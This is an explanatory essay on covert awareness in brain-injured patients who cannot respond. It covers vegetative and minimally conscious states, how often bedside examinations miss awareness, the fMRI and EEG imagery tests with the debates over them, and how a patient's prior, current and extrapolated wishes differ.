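# Covert awareness in unresponsive patients, and how their wishes might be known

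## States of consciousness after brain injury, and three kinds of wish

A severe brain injury can leave a person alive for months or years with little or no sign of awareness. The usual causes are a blow to the head, a stroke, or a cardiac arrest that cuts off the brain's oxygen. Doctors call the resulting conditions disorders of consciousness. Some of these patients are aware although nobody examining them at the bedside can tell, which researchers call covert awareness. McDonough (2026), in *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma*, traces the discovery to 2006, when a woman in an apparently vegetative state responded in a brain scanner to a request to imagine playing tennis. An international team has since found such responses in about a quarter of tested patients who followed no commands at the bedside. In rare cases, patients have also answered yes-or-no questions this way. A patient who cannot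 speak or move but still understands what people say may also have wishes, and the people caring for her would need a way to find out what they are.

### Wakefulness and awareness

Neurologists split consciousness into two parts, wakefulness and awareness. The signs of wakefulness, also called arousal, are open eyes and a cycle of sleeping and waking. Awareness is the experience of oneself and one's surroundings, such as hearing a voice, feeling the cold or recognising a face. The evidence review behind the American guideline on these patients, *Comprehensive systematic review update summary* (Giacino, Katz and colleagues, 2018), links wakefulness to the brainstem, at the base of the brain, and awareness to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

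A brain injury can leave a person awake but not aware. Wakefulness and awareness usually occur together, so open eyes can be mistaken for proof of awareness. Owen, Schiff and Laureys (2016), in *The Assessment of Conscious Awareness in the Vegetative State*, report that in the vegetative state the brainstem is relatively intact while both cerebral hemispheres are widely and severely damaged. In most studies, the cortex of these patients uses energy at 40 to 50 per cent of the normal rate.

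### From coma to emergence

A patient in a coma is neither awake nor aware. The eyes stay closed, and neither a loud voice nor a hard pinch opens them. Any movement is a reflex. Coma differs from brain death, in which, as AAPM&R's *Disorders of consciousness* explains, the whole brain, including the brainstem, has permanently stopped working. Most patients who survive a coma open their eyes within about two weeks.

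A patient who opens their eyes but shows no sign of awareness is in a vegetative state. Families often find this the hardest condition to look at, because the patient still sleeps and wakes, yawns, blinks, startles at noises, and may grimace, cry or make sounds. But the patient does not squeeze a hand when asked or watch a visitor cross the room. Owen and colleagues attribute the grimaces and cries mainly to surviving circuits in the brainstem and limbic cortex. Even a spoken word does not settle the diagnosis by itself. Owen and colleagues also describe a patient, vegetative for 20 years, who occasionally said a single word, typically an epithet, with no prompt from the surroundings. Scans showed small islands of higher activity in the left hemisphere, which normally handles language, although the brain's overall metabolic rate was less than half of normal.

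The doctors who introduced the name "vegetative state" in 1972 meant that the body's "vegetative" functions, such as breathing and digestion, continue, but many people heard "vegetable". Laureys, Celesia and colleagues (2010) proposed a replacement in the title of their paper, *Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, partly to end that association and partly because brain imaging had made confident claims about these patients' awareness look unsafe. They chose "unresponsive" over "unaware" because an examiner can see that a patient does not respond but can only infer that she is unaware. Both names are still used.

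A minimally conscious patient gives slight but definite signs of awareness. The signs come and go, which makes the state hard to recognise, but they recur often enough, last long enough or are complex enough that reflex cannot explain them. Clinicians have had formal criteria for the state since 2002 and have later divided it in two. In the minimally conscious state "minus", the patient may follow a moving mirror with the eyes, move a hand towards the spot where someone is pinching, reach for an object, or smile at an appropriate moment. In the "plus" state the patient also shows some use of language, by following simple commands, saying intelligible words or communicating on purpose. Schnakers, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *What names for covert awareness?*, note that "minus" patients have lower metabolism in a left temporal area associated with language, as well as in regions that researchers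 associate with consciousness. So a patient may be classed as "minus" because the injury has damaged her understanding of speech, and she may be no less aware of her surroundings than a "plus" patient.

Patients leave the minimally conscious state when they can either communicate reliably or use ordinary objects for their purpose. Joseph Giacino, who developed the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, the standard scored bedside examination, told McDonough that patients pass the first test by reliably answering six yes-or-no questions in a row, and the second by an action such as putting a cup to the mouth. Clinicians call this emergence, and the threshold is low. *Behavioral Assessment of Patients with Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes people at this stage as typically confused, with disorientation, inattention, forgetfulness, disturbed sleep and symptoms that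 vary in severity.

According to Bodien and colleagues, recovery often follows the order above (coma, vegetative state, minimally conscious minus, then plus, then emergence). Many patients stop partway, and many move back and forth between states. *Practice guideline update recommendations summary* (Giacino, Katz and colleagues, 2018) cites one study's estimate that a morning examination has a 30 per cent chance of revealing minimally conscious behaviour in a patient thought to be vegetative.

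In 1994 an American task force called the vegetative state permanent after three months, or after twelve if the cause was a blow to the head. Giacino and colleagues later replaced "permanent" with "chronic" because too many patients had recovered late. In one group of 50 patients, unconscious for about eleven months on average, ten regained consciousness between 14 and 28 months after the injury. In another study, 8 of 17 patients who could not follow a command at one year could do so within five years. Still, most patients who pass the 1994 time limits stay in the vegetative state, and most who recover late remain severely disabled. The outlook is better for patients who reach the minimally conscious state in the first five months, and better still if the cause was traumatic.

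Some famous awakenings are less sudden than they seem. Terry Wallis, an American thought to be vegetative, made headlines when he began to speak 19 years after a car accident. Laureys and colleagues point out that, according to his medical records, he was in the minimally conscious state within a year of the accident.

### Locked-in syndrome

A person with locked-in syndrome can look vegetative, with eyes open, body still and no speech, but can look up when asked. The usual cause is damage to the front of the pons, the part of the brainstem through which the brain's commands to the muscles pass. The person is paralysed in all four limbs and cannot speak, but can think, perceive and communicate by a code of eye movements or blinks. Because consciousness is intact, locked-in syndrome is not a disorder of consciousness, though doctors sometimes mistake it for one. In the complete form, the person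 cannot move even their eyes. Advanced motor neurone disease (ALS) or severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, an illness of the nerves outside the brain, can lead to a similar condition that does not begin with a brain injury.

### Inferring awareness in someone else

Because we cannot observe another person's awareness directly, we infer it, usually without noticing, from what they say and do. Owen and colleagues argue that, philosophical doubts aside, the only reliable way to learn whether someone is aware is to ask them. The person might answer with a sentence or a blink. Observers therefore depend on the person's ability to signal awareness, which an aware person may lack.

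To squeeze a doctor's hand when asked, a patient must be awake, hear the words, understand them, hold them in mind and be willing to comply. Her brain must then start the movement, and her nerves and muscles must carry it out. Deafness, aphasia (the loss of language through brain damage), sedative drugs, pain, drowsiness and paralysis can each prevent the squeeze, and the doctor cannot tell from a limp hand which of them is responsible.

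If a patient squeezes a hand repeatedly on request, and seldom otherwise, that is good evidence of awareness. The lack of a squeeze is much weaker evidence that the patient is unaware, yet the diagnosis of a vegetative state rests largely on such missing responses. Bodien and colleagues recommend careful examination of behaviour because medicine has no "ground-truth index of consciousness" to check it against. Julia Tavalaro, who later wrote the memoir *Look Up for Yes*, was one patient whose awareness was missed. After a brain injury she spent more than six years in a care centre, conscious and able to feel, where she was called "the vegetable".

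### Covert awareness and cognitive motor dissociation

Brain imaging can also show whether a patient responds to a request. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, and electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical signals through the scalp. With either method, a researcher can ask a patient to imagine a movement and check whether the patient's brain activity changes in response.

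Researchers have never agreed on a name for patients who pass such a test. Schnakers and colleagues found 25 names in 161 papers published since 2006, and about a third of the papers that used a name switched between several. The two main names are "covert awareness" and "cognitive motor dissociation". "Covert awareness" means awareness that a bedside examination fails to reveal. It first appeared in the title of a 2007 article that did not define it. The neurologist Nicholas Schiff introduced "cognitive motor dissociation" in 2015. The 2024 study *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* uses it for people with severe brain injury who show no behavioural response to commands but show brain activation on fMRI or EEG when given a mental task.

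Covert awareness and cognitive motor dissociation are different, though writers often treat the terms as synonyms. In an invented case, a man of forty is examined three months after a motorcycle crash. His eyes follow a mirror moved slowly in front of his face on three consecutive days. He never squeezes a hand, nods or speaks. His diagnosis is minimally conscious state "minus", and the ward staff already accept that he is aware. In a scanner, a researcher asks him to imagine playing tennis, then to rest, then to imagine tennis again. The regions of his brain that prepare movement become active each time she asks for tennis and quieten each time she tells him to rest. He has cognitive motor dissociation, but his awareness was already evident from his behaviour. The scan showed a covert ability to understand language and follow an instruction.

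Suppose instead that his eyes did not follow the mirror. A bedside examination would then find him vegetative, and the same scan would reveal both covert awareness and cognitive motor dissociation. Or suppose he is aware but shows no outward sign of it, and the crash has destroyed his understanding of speech. He hears the researcher's voice as noise and follows no instructions, in the scanner or out of it. He has covert awareness without cognitive motor dissociation, and a test that relies on spoken commands will not detect it.

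The first version of this man's case also shows a small problem with the original definition. Schiff wrote of patients with "non-purposeful or absent behavioral responses", but following a mirror is purposeful, as Schnakers and colleagues observe. The 2024 wording avoids this problem by referring only to commands. Under that wording, a count of patients with cognitive motor dissociation includes some whom nobody had thought unconscious.

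### Three kinds of wish

We can know that a patient is aware without knowing what she wants, and the word "wish" can mean three different things here. Another invented case shows how they differ. A woman of sixty watched her brother die slowly on a ventilator and told her daughter afterwards that she would refuse life support. Two years later, she is hit by a car. She is now in hospital on a ventilator, with a broken pelvis. Her eyes are open, but she does not respond to any command.

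What she told her daughter is a prior preference, a wish from before the injury. Other people can find evidence of it, such as the daughter's memory of the conversation and perhaps a signed document. In *Empowering the voiceless*, Istace (2022) describes previously expressed wishes as the first thing a substitute decision-maker should go by. The weakness of her wish is that she formed it in good health, about a situation she had to imagine, and with her brother's illness in mind. Giacino and colleagues warn that values can change during an illness and advise clinicians to revisit them.

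Her current volition is whatever she wants now. She may want only for the pain in her pelvis to stop. That wish would neither repeat nor withdraw her refusal of life support; she may not know that she is on a ventilator, or remember the conversation with her daughter. Only she, as she is now, can provide evidence of her current volition. Istace notes that imaging might already let doctors ask some patients whether they are in pain. In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026), a palliative care specialist, hopes that such techniques will give a view of a patient's present state of mind. The injured woman may have a current wish even if no technique can detect it. If she is unconscious, she has no current volition, though her prior preference still stands.

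Extrapolated volition is what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. If someone could explain to her how likely she is to recover, how people with similar injuries live years later and how well drugs could control her pain, and she then had some weeks with a clear head, she might stand by her refusal. She might instead decide that she had been picturing her brother's death when she refused, and that her own case is different. No document or scan contains the answer, because she has never had those weeks. Other people have to construct it from her past statements, any response she gives now and the medical facts, and a relative with strong views could easily end up with his own opinion instead of hers.

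Relatives already do something close to this when they use substituted judgement, deciding as the patient would have decided. But a daughter can do that faithfully and just repeat her mother's refusal. Extrapolation requires her to ask whether her mother, with better information, would have changed her mind. If a scan one day showed that her mother was in pain and wanted it to stop, the daughter might take that as a request to turn off the ventilator, when her mother may be asking for morphine.

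## How often the bedside examination misses awareness

A vegetative diagnosis is based on a lack of responses, so doctors can get it wrong by examining the patient at a bad moment or for too short a time. Since the early 1990s, several teams have measured how often this happens by giving more thorough examinations to patients whom other doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. Depending on the study, between 18 and 43 per cent of these patients showed some awareness.

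Anyone in the room could have seen the signs these teams found, such as eyes following a mirror or a finger pressing a buzzer on request. The percentages therefore show how often an ordinary examination misses awareness that a better one finds. They do not measure the rate of covert awareness, which no bedside examination reveals.

### The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised

Most later studies used the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised as the better examination. It has 23 items in six subscales covering hearing, vision, movement, the mouth and speech, communication, and arousal. In each subscale, the lowest items are reflexes and the highest are behaviours that need the cortex.

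Wannez, Heine and colleagues (2017), in *The Repetition of Behavioral Assessments in Diagnosis of Disorders of Consciousness*, describe how an examination runs. The examiner usually raises the patient's chest in bed to keep her alert, then watches for at least a minute to see which movements she makes unprompted. If she is drowsy, the examiner rouses her by a set routine. The examiner then presents stimuli and gives instructions, such as "move your feet". A response to a command counts only if it occurs on at least three of four trials, so that one coincidental movement does not change the diagnosis. The examination took their team 25 to 50 minutes.

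The scores translate into a diagnosis by fixed cut-offs, which Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009) set out in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*:

| Subscale | Vegetative (all must hold) | Minimally conscious (any one is enough) | Emerged (either is enough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory | 0–2 | 3–4: moves to command | |
| Visual | 0–1 | 2–5: fixes on, follows or locates an object | |
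| Motor | 0–2 | 3–5: for example, locates a painful touch | 6: uses objects for their purpose |
| Mouth and speech | 0–2 | 3: says intelligible words | |
| Communication | 0 | 1: communicates on purpose, unreliably | 2: communicates reliably |
| Arousal | 0–2 | | |

A patient who follows no commands but holds her gaze on an object is minimally conscious, whatever her other scores. The total score is a poor guide because, by these cut-offs, one patient can have 9 points and still be vegetative while another is minimally conscious with fewer. Wannez and colleagues therefore classified patients by their behaviours, not their total scores.

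### When other teams looked again

Childs and colleagues (1993), in *Accuracy of diagnosis of persistent vegetative state*, reviewed 193 patients referred to a brain injury rehabilitation unit over five years. Of these, 49 were more than a month past their injury and had been diagnosed with coma or vegetative state before admission. The unit found the diagnosis wrong in 18 (37 per cent). The rate was 48 per cent among patients whose injury was traumatic and more than three months old. Some of the 18 may have regained awareness between referral and admission, since many patients do so in the first months.

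*Misdiagnosis of the vegetative state* (Andrews, Murphy and colleagues, 1996) reviewed the records of 40 patients admitted to a specialist British unit with a diagnosis of vegetative state. It left out patients admitted within six months of their injury, to try to avoid counting recovery as misdiagnosis. Occupational therapists had worked with each patient in two half-hour sessions a day for six weeks, looking for any movement, however slight, that could press a touch-sensitive buzzer. Patients counted as misdiagnosed if they followed commands at least nine times out of ten within the six weeks. Seventeen of the 40 (43 per cent) were misdiagnosed by this standard, with an exception made for one man whose responses the unit itself had missed for months. Doctors had presumed seven of the 17 vegetative for over a year, including three for more than four years.

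Several of the 17 were far more than minimally aware. Twelve could spell short messages by pressing the buzzer when a therapist reading out the alphabet reached the right letter. Eleven knew who they were, where they were and the date, and eight could write a letter to relatives. But Andrews and colleagues ran the only unit of its kind in Britain, and they concede that doctors may have sent it an unrepresentative group.

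Schnakers and colleagues were the first of these teams to use the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised as the standard. They recruited 103 patients from Belgian intensive care, neurology and rehabilitation units. They compared the scale's results with the diagnosis made by each patient's clinical team, which counted only if every member agreed. Of 44 patients whose teams agreed they were vegetative, 18 (41 per cent) showed signs of awareness on a single examination. Where the teams had disagreed, 16 of 18 patients showed such signs.

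The examiners knew the team's diagnosis beforehand, which may have inclined them to find what the team had missed. In eight of the 18 corrections, the only evidence was that the patient's eyes fixed on something or followed it. Without those eight, the rate falls to 23 per cent.

Researchers disagree about whether to leave them out. Wade, in *How often is the diagnosis of the permanent vegetative state incorrect?*, denies that following an object with the eyes is valid evidence of awareness. *From scales to circuits* (2025) also reports growing doubt about gaze fixation, the lowest visual score that counts as a sign of awareness.

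Wade reviewed five studies, including two that looked outside specialist units. In four American nursing homes, 11 of the 62 residents (18 per cent) whom staff had identified as vegetative showed signs of awareness, two of them because they had improved since staff identified them. In a Dutch national survey, an outside assessor found that 17 of 41 patients (41 per cent) were aware to some degree. Eleven of the 17 were in the "minus" state, and only two were fully conscious.

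### One examination or several

Because signs of awareness come and go, Wannez and colleagues examined 123 patients at least six times within ten days to measure how much a single session misses. All the patients had lived with a disorder of consciousness for months or years. The team treated the best diagnosis from the six sessions as correct and checked how often fewer sessions would have led to a lower one.

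After one session the diagnosis was too low in 36 per cent of patients. The figure dropped to 24 per cent after two sessions, 17 after three, 9 after four and 5 after five. Of 62 patients who looked vegetative at the first session, 22 were found to be minimally conscious by the last, including 16 who could understand and carry out an instruction.

Recovery during the study does not explain this, because the pattern held when the team put the sessions in reverse or random order. Stray false positives do not explain it either, since the pattern also held among the 100 patients who reached their best diagnosis at least twice. But the study treated the best of six sessions as the truth, so the error after six is zero by definition, and further sessions might have found more signs of awareness. Among the 58 patients who had a seventh session, five sessions missed 10 per cent and six missed 3 per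 cent when judged against all seven. Wannez and colleagues recommend at least five sessions because the difference from their standard was no longer statistically significant at that point, but a few errors remain.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus*, compared ward diagnoses in Hangzhou, China, with the results of single and repeated examinations using the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Of 89 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed as vegetative, 22 (25 per cent) were minimally conscious on a single examination. On five or more examinations within a week, 34 (38 per cent) were minimally conscious and one more had emerged from that state. Judged against a single examination, the Hangzhou clinicians had a lower error rate than Belgian clinicians a decade earlier, and Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors now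 understand these conditions better. However, the error rate was about as high as in earlier studies when the diagnoses were compared with repeated examinations.

### Whether "40 per cent" still holds

Keech, Schnakers and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Neurobehavioral Assessment for Patients with Disorders of Consciousness*, still put misdiagnosis at about 40 per cent, and *Cross-cultural adaptation and multicentric validation of the Italian version* (2025) gives "up to 40%" where examiners do not use validated tools repeatedly. Both take the number from older work. Nobody appears to have measured a new rate in 2025 or 2026, and the most recent one comes from the Hangzhou patients, examined between 2017 and 2019. *From scales to circuits* set aside 46.5 per cent of its vegetative patients as probably misdiagnosed, but this is not an updated rate, because it came from the researchers'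 own sorting of patients and not from a better bedside examination.

Wade thinks that the 40 per cent "misrepresents the data". Pooling the five studies, he counts 80 reclassified patients out of 236, or 34 per cent, and most of them moved only a little way across what he considers an artificial boundary. He adds that researchers look for errors in one direction only, and that patients who were fully aware all along would not emerge confused and forgetful, as patients typically do. (Wade discloses that he is sometimes paid to assess such patients.)

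He is right that the figure does not mean 40 per cent of vegetative patients are fully alert, as some relatives assume. He also has a point that studies find errors in only one direction, although Wang and colleagues have since reported the opposite error in one of 48 patients whom clinicians had called minimally conscious. But "usually minimal" does not fit the misdiagnosed patients Andrews and colleagues found, most of whom could spell out messages. Even a correction from vegetative to minimally conscious can matter. Schnakers and colleagues cite imaging evidence that minimally conscious patients process pain much as healthy people do, so they may need painkillers.

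Forty per cent is still a fair rough estimate for a vegetative diagnosis that rests on the general impression of ward staff. It is much too high for a patient who has had five or more examinations with the scale. It is unclear how many patients are examined that often, but probably not most. Keech and colleagues note that physicians rarely use the scale and mostly rely on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a quick tool for identifying coma and grading the severity of a brain injury.

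People also confuse the 40 per cent with the finding that about a quarter of tested patients who follow no command at the bedside show brain activity that follows one. The two figures cannot be added to get 65 per cent. Suppose ward staff call 100 patients vegetative and repeated examination finds signs of awareness in 38. Only the other 62 can have covert awareness, and we cannot assume that a quarter of them do, because that figure comes from a group that included patients already known to be minimally conscious.

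### Why examiners miss it

Paralysis is the most obvious cause. All 17 of the misdiagnosed patients in the British unit depended on others for every physical need, and 15 of them had no useful movement except pressing the buzzer. Patient B, the man whose responses the unit missed, arrived with joints so contracted that he needed surgery and a long programme of physical care before anyone could seat him properly. Once he was seated, 25 weeks after his admission, the staff first noticed a slight shrug of one shoulder, which was enough to work the buzzer. From their later conversations with him, they concluded that he had been aware for some time.

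Blind patients cannot pass the visual items, and following with the eyes is often the first sign of awareness an examiner finds. Eleven of the same 17 patients were blind or had severely impaired sight. Their doctors had probably mistaken a failure to track, or to blink at a sudden approach, for a lack of awareness. Deaf patients likewise cannot respond to spoken commands, but the British study could not show how often deafness hides awareness. Andrews and colleagues assumed that none of the 17 was deaf, since all followed spoken instructions. A deaf patient would have failed their test and might have stayed among the ten they classed as vegetative.

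Aphasia can distort scores even on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. In *Rehabilitation Outcomes in Patients Who Regained Consciousness* (2026), clinicians overruled low scores for 11 patients because they judged that severe aphasia or motor impairment had caused the scale to misclassify them. Items that don't require language can help. In Hangzhou, repeated examinations reclassified 34 patients as minimally conscious, 26 of them on the visual subscale and only four on the auditory one. According to Wang and colleagues, examiners also get more responses with a moving mirror than with a moving object, and with the patient's own name than with other sounds.

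Arousal fluctuates even when the injury is stable. Each of the six sessions in the Liège study, taken alone, gave the wrong diagnosis in 31 to 37 per cent of patients. Cortese, Riganello and colleagues (2015), in *Coma recovery scale-r*, found higher scores in the morning than in the afternoon among 19 patients over 13 weeks of rehabilitation. Repeated examination is the remedy, but it takes staff time. *SECONDs administration guidelines* describes a shorter scale that takes about seven minutes and requires less training.

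Sedative drugs also hide awareness, and the published rates mostly leave this out. Schnakers and colleagues excluded anyone sedated in the previous 24 hours, and Wang and colleagues anyone sedated in the previous 72, so the error rate could be higher on wards where patients are still on sedatives. Wade reports that most experts have seen a few minimally conscious patients improve considerably once doctors cut unnecessary drugs. He also describes a woman on a ventilator, with spinal cord and brainstem damage, whom a specialist service had diagnosed with a disorder of consciousness. She "woke up" when given an antidepressant and proved to have full mental capacity. Severe depression had kept her from using what little movement she had left.

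The examiner's skill matters as well. Childs and colleagues blamed misdiagnosis on confused terminology, too little observation and a lack of training. Senior doctors also make these errors. Hospital consultants referred nearly all the patients in the British study, and in most cases a neurologist, neurosurgeon or rehabilitation specialist had made the diagnosis. The unit in that study recognised two misdiagnosed patients in 1992, one in 1993, four in 1994 and ten in 1995, with no obvious change in the kind of patient arriving. Andrews and colleagues credit their team's growing experience and better methods. If they are right, some patients the unit saw in 1992 and 1993 may have been aware without anyone finding out.

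### Movements too small to see

Even a skilled examiner can score only the movements she notices. Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025), in *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, tested whether a camera could detect smaller ones. Their software, SeeMe, tracks facial pores at a resolution of about 0.2 millimetres. They used it on 37 patients who had arrived comatose at a hospital in Stony Brook, New York, and on 16 healthy volunteers. Patients heard the commands "open your eyes", "stick out your tongue" and "show me a smile" through headphones, ten times each, at least half a minute apart. A recording counted as positive if the relevant part of the face moved after at least three of the ten commands.

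The SeeMe software detected a response to "open your eyes" in 30 of 36 patients, and clinicians detected one in 25. SeeMe detected it 9.1 days after the injury on average, compared with 13.2 days for the clinicians. It did so before the clinicians in 16 of the 30 patients, at the same time in 11 and after them in three. It also detected mouth movements in 16 of the 17 patients with usable recordings of the mouth. Raters who watched the same videos without knowing the software's results saw responses to an average of 2.8 out of ten commands, while SeeMe detected responses to 5.4.

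Eye-opening is weak evidence of awareness. The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised treats it as a sign of arousal, and patients might open their eyes at the sound of a voice in the headphones, whatever it said. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to use the movement alone to identify which command the patient had heard. They report that eye-opening was 81 per cent specific to "open your eyes", which suggests that many of the patients understood the words. Patients who made larger and more frequent movements also tended to be in better condition at discharge. But the study took place at one hospital, fewer than half of the 872 recordings were usable, and the patients were in the first weeks after injury, when many recover anyway. It is not yet known whether the method would work on someone who has been unresponsive for years.

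Cheng and colleagues suspect that many covertly conscious patients make movements that clinicians miss. If they are right, some patients who seem to follow commands only in their brain activity are also moving their faces by a fraction of a millimetre.

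## Detecting a followed command in brain activity

A patient who cannot move her hand may still be able to imagine moving it, and since 2006 researchers have used this to give patients commands that need no muscles. As in a bedside exam, they repeat one specific command several times and check whether the response starts when they ask for it and stops when they tell the patient to rest. Here the response is a pattern of brain activity rather than a movement, and the result depends a good deal on which patterns they accept.

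### The imagery test in the scanner

The rise in blood oxygen that an fMRI scanner detects takes about five seconds to peak, so a passing thought is hard to pick out. Researchers therefore ask patients to keep thinking for long stretches.

The patient lies in the scanner wearing headphones. A voice tells her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds, then to relax for a similar time, and the cycle repeats. For the second task, the voice asks her to imagine walking from room to room in her own home.

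Healthy people who imagine playing tennis show more activity in the supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps to plan coordinated movements. When they imagine walking around their home, activity increases in the parahippocampal gyrus, a fold on the inner underside of the brain that responds to places, and in the posterior parietal lobe and lateral premotor cortex. Using two tasks helps to avoid mistaking general arousal for a followed command. The sound of a voice might rouse a patient and raise activity across her whole brain, but that would not produce a movement pattern after one instruction and a place pattern after the other.

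Analysis software divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes. For each cube, it predicts the signal that would appear if that spot were active during imagery and inactive during rest. This signal would rise after the instruction, stay high for the rest of the 30 seconds and fall after the cue to relax. The software then calculates how likely the measured signal would be to match the prediction this closely by chance.

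If researchers accepted any match with less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance, about 2,500 of 50,000 cubes would pass even if the patient ignored the instructions. They therefore set a much stricter threshold for each cube, often one that keeps the chance of even a single false match anywhere in the brain below 5 per cent. As a result, they can miss weak but real responses.

### The 2006 patient

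Adrian Owen, a neuroscientist then working in Cambridge, and his colleagues reported the first positive result in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006). According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, the patient was a 23-year-old woman who was still vegetative five months after a severe traumatic brain injury.

Owen's team first compared her brain's response to spoken sentences with its response to meaningless noise. Her speech areas reacted to the sentences much as those of healthy people do. Sentences with ambiguous words also produced extra activity in a left frontal region, as they do when people work out a meaning. The team did not take this as proof of awareness, because the brain can process some speech during sleep or under anaesthesia.

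They then gave her the imagery test. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, her supplementary motor area became active. When they asked her to imagine walking through her house, activity appeared in the parahippocampal gyrus, posterior parietal lobe and lateral premotor cortex. In all four regions, her activity was statistically indistinguishable from that of 12 healthy volunteers. Owen and his colleagues concluded that she was aware "beyond any doubt", and that her decision to cooperate was a clear act of intention.

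### Could the words have done it?

*Science*, which had published the case, printed two critical comments and a reply the following March. In his *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007), Daniel Greenberg, a psychologist in Los Angeles, asked how anyone knew that the woman had taken the sentences as instructions. Each one ended by naming the thing to imagine, so the last word might have set off the activity without her being conscious. He proposed testing her with a sentence that contained no instruction, such as "Sharleen was playing tennis", and with an instruction to imagine visiting the rooms of her home after playing tennis. If she understood the instruction, the activity should match the house task, but if her brain was only reacting to the final word, it should match tennis.

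Nachev and Husain (2007), in a comment with the same title, objected to the inference itself. People who imagine playing tennis show a certain pattern of activity, but it does not follow that anyone with the pattern is imagining tennis. Words connected with an action can activate the brain areas for that action involuntarily, sometimes without awareness. Nachev and Husain thought the instruction to relax was a poor comparison because it contains no word like "tennis", and suggested "do not imagine playing tennis" instead.

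They also disputed the word "decision", arguing that an experiment that cannot detect a refusal does not test whether the patient can choose. If the scan had shown nothing, Owen's team would have concluded that the woman was unaware, without considering that she might have declined to take part.

Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) accepted in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* that a word such as "tennis" can trigger an automatic response. They wrote that such responses last a few seconds and appear in areas that process words. The woman's activity lasted the full 30 seconds, until the cue to rest, and appeared in areas that people use for imagery. The researchers also ran a version of Greenberg's first test, in which a healthy volunteer in the scanner heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" with no instruction to imagine anything. They analysed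 the scans exactly as they had analysed the patient's and found no sustained activity in any of the regions.

The argument from duration is a good one. Nachev and Husain had written that duration could not settle the matter because the blood signal is sluggish, but a lag of some seconds would not explain 30 seconds of activity. Nobody in the exchange could point to a case in which a single word had triggered activity in these regions that lasted 30 seconds and then ended on cue. Owen and his colleagues also reasonably objected to Nachev and Husain's demand for proof that the activity could never occur without conscious imagery, since no finite number of experiments could supply it.

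The experiment with the neutral sentences is much weaker than the argument it supports. It tested only one person, whose brain was healthy, so it cannot show how a badly injured brain responds to a word. The reply reports no result for Greenberg's second sentence, which was the better test because the instruction's meaning conflicts with its last word. The suggested "do not imagine" control would have had its own problem, because people told not to think of tennis tend to think of it.

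The objection about choice still stands. A woman who understood the voice but was too tired, frightened or angry to cooperate would have produced the same blank scan as an unconscious woman. The 2006 scan is evidence that this woman understood two instructions, kept each in mind for half a minute and stopped when told to. That is a lot to learn about someone diagnosed as vegetative, but it doesn't show what she wanted. Later experiments came closer to testing choice by letting patients answer a question by choosing which scene to imagine.

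Nachev later made a more philosophical version of the case with the philosopher Peter Hacker. Nachev and Hacker (2010) start from the premise that only someone able to act or communicate can show that they are thinking, and unresponsive patients lack that ability. Scientists learned which brain activity accompanies imagining tennis from volunteers who could confirm that they had imagined it. Interpreting the same activity the same way in a patient who can confirm nothing is an assumption, although it is easier to accept when the activity follows several different instructions, starts and stops on time, and appears in the expected places.

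### The same test with electrodes

Many hospitals already own an EEG machine, which is cheaper than a scanner and can be brought to the bedside. It records the rhythmic rise and fall of electrical activity in large groups of brain cells. When a person moves or imagines moving, rhythms between about 7 and 30 cycles a second weaken over the parts of the cortex that control movement. The weakening is strongest on the side of the brain opposite the hand, so a right-hand movement shows up mainly on the left.

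Damian Cruse, Owen and colleagues built a test on this in *Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state* (2011). At the start of each block, they told the patient to imagine moving her right hand, or in other blocks her toes, whenever she heard a tone. They then played fifteen tones, a few seconds apart, without repeating the instruction. To follow it, a patient had to understand the instruction and remember it for about a minute while attending to the tones.

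The change in rhythm after one tone is too faint to spot by eye, so the team used a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. For each tone, the computer measured the strength of the signal in four frequency bands, at 25 electrodes and 300 moments, which makes 30,000 numbers. The classifier learned how much weight to give each number in choosing between "hand" and "toes", using trials that the researchers had labelled. To test it on trials it had not seen, the team left out one hand block and the toe block next to it, trained the classifier on the rest, and counted how many of the left-out trials it labelled correctly. They repeated this until every block had been left out.

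Since there are two labels, guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy. If a classifier does reliably better on unseen trials, the patient's brain activity must have differed between the hand and toe blocks, though the classifier does not show what the difference was.

The team reported that the method worked for most of the healthy volunteers and for 3 of 16 patients diagnosed as vegetative. According to *A Feasibility Study of an Improved Procedure for Using EEG*, accuracy in the three patients ranged from 61 to 78 per cent. Even the patient with the highest accuracy produced the "wrong" pattern on about a fifth of the tones, so the evidence for awareness was statistical.

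### How trials that resemble each other mislead

Another group asked for the data, and Cruse's team shared the recordings of all the patients and five volunteers, along with the software. The group's paper, *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, 2013), found no statistical evidence that any of the patients had done the task. The group did not doubt that unresponsive patients can be covertly aware, and one of its members, Nicholas Schiff, later coined the term "cognitive motor dissociation".

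They first looked at the raw signal. The volunteers' EEG was clean, but the patients' consisted mainly of slow waves, which are common in severe brain damage, deep sleep and anaesthesia. The patients' EEG also contained a lot of electrical noise from muscles in the head, and the amount varied from block to block.

In the original study, Cruse's team calculated the odds as if every tone were a separate test, like a fresh toss of a coin. The *Webappendix for Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* uses coins to explain the mistake. If you toss a penny 100 times, you will get fewer than 40 heads or more than 60 about 3.5 per cent of the time. If you toss a ten-cent piece only ten times and count each toss as ten, you will get a result outside that range about 34 per cent of the time. Someone who believed you had made 100 separate tosses would mistake a fairly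 common result for a rare one.

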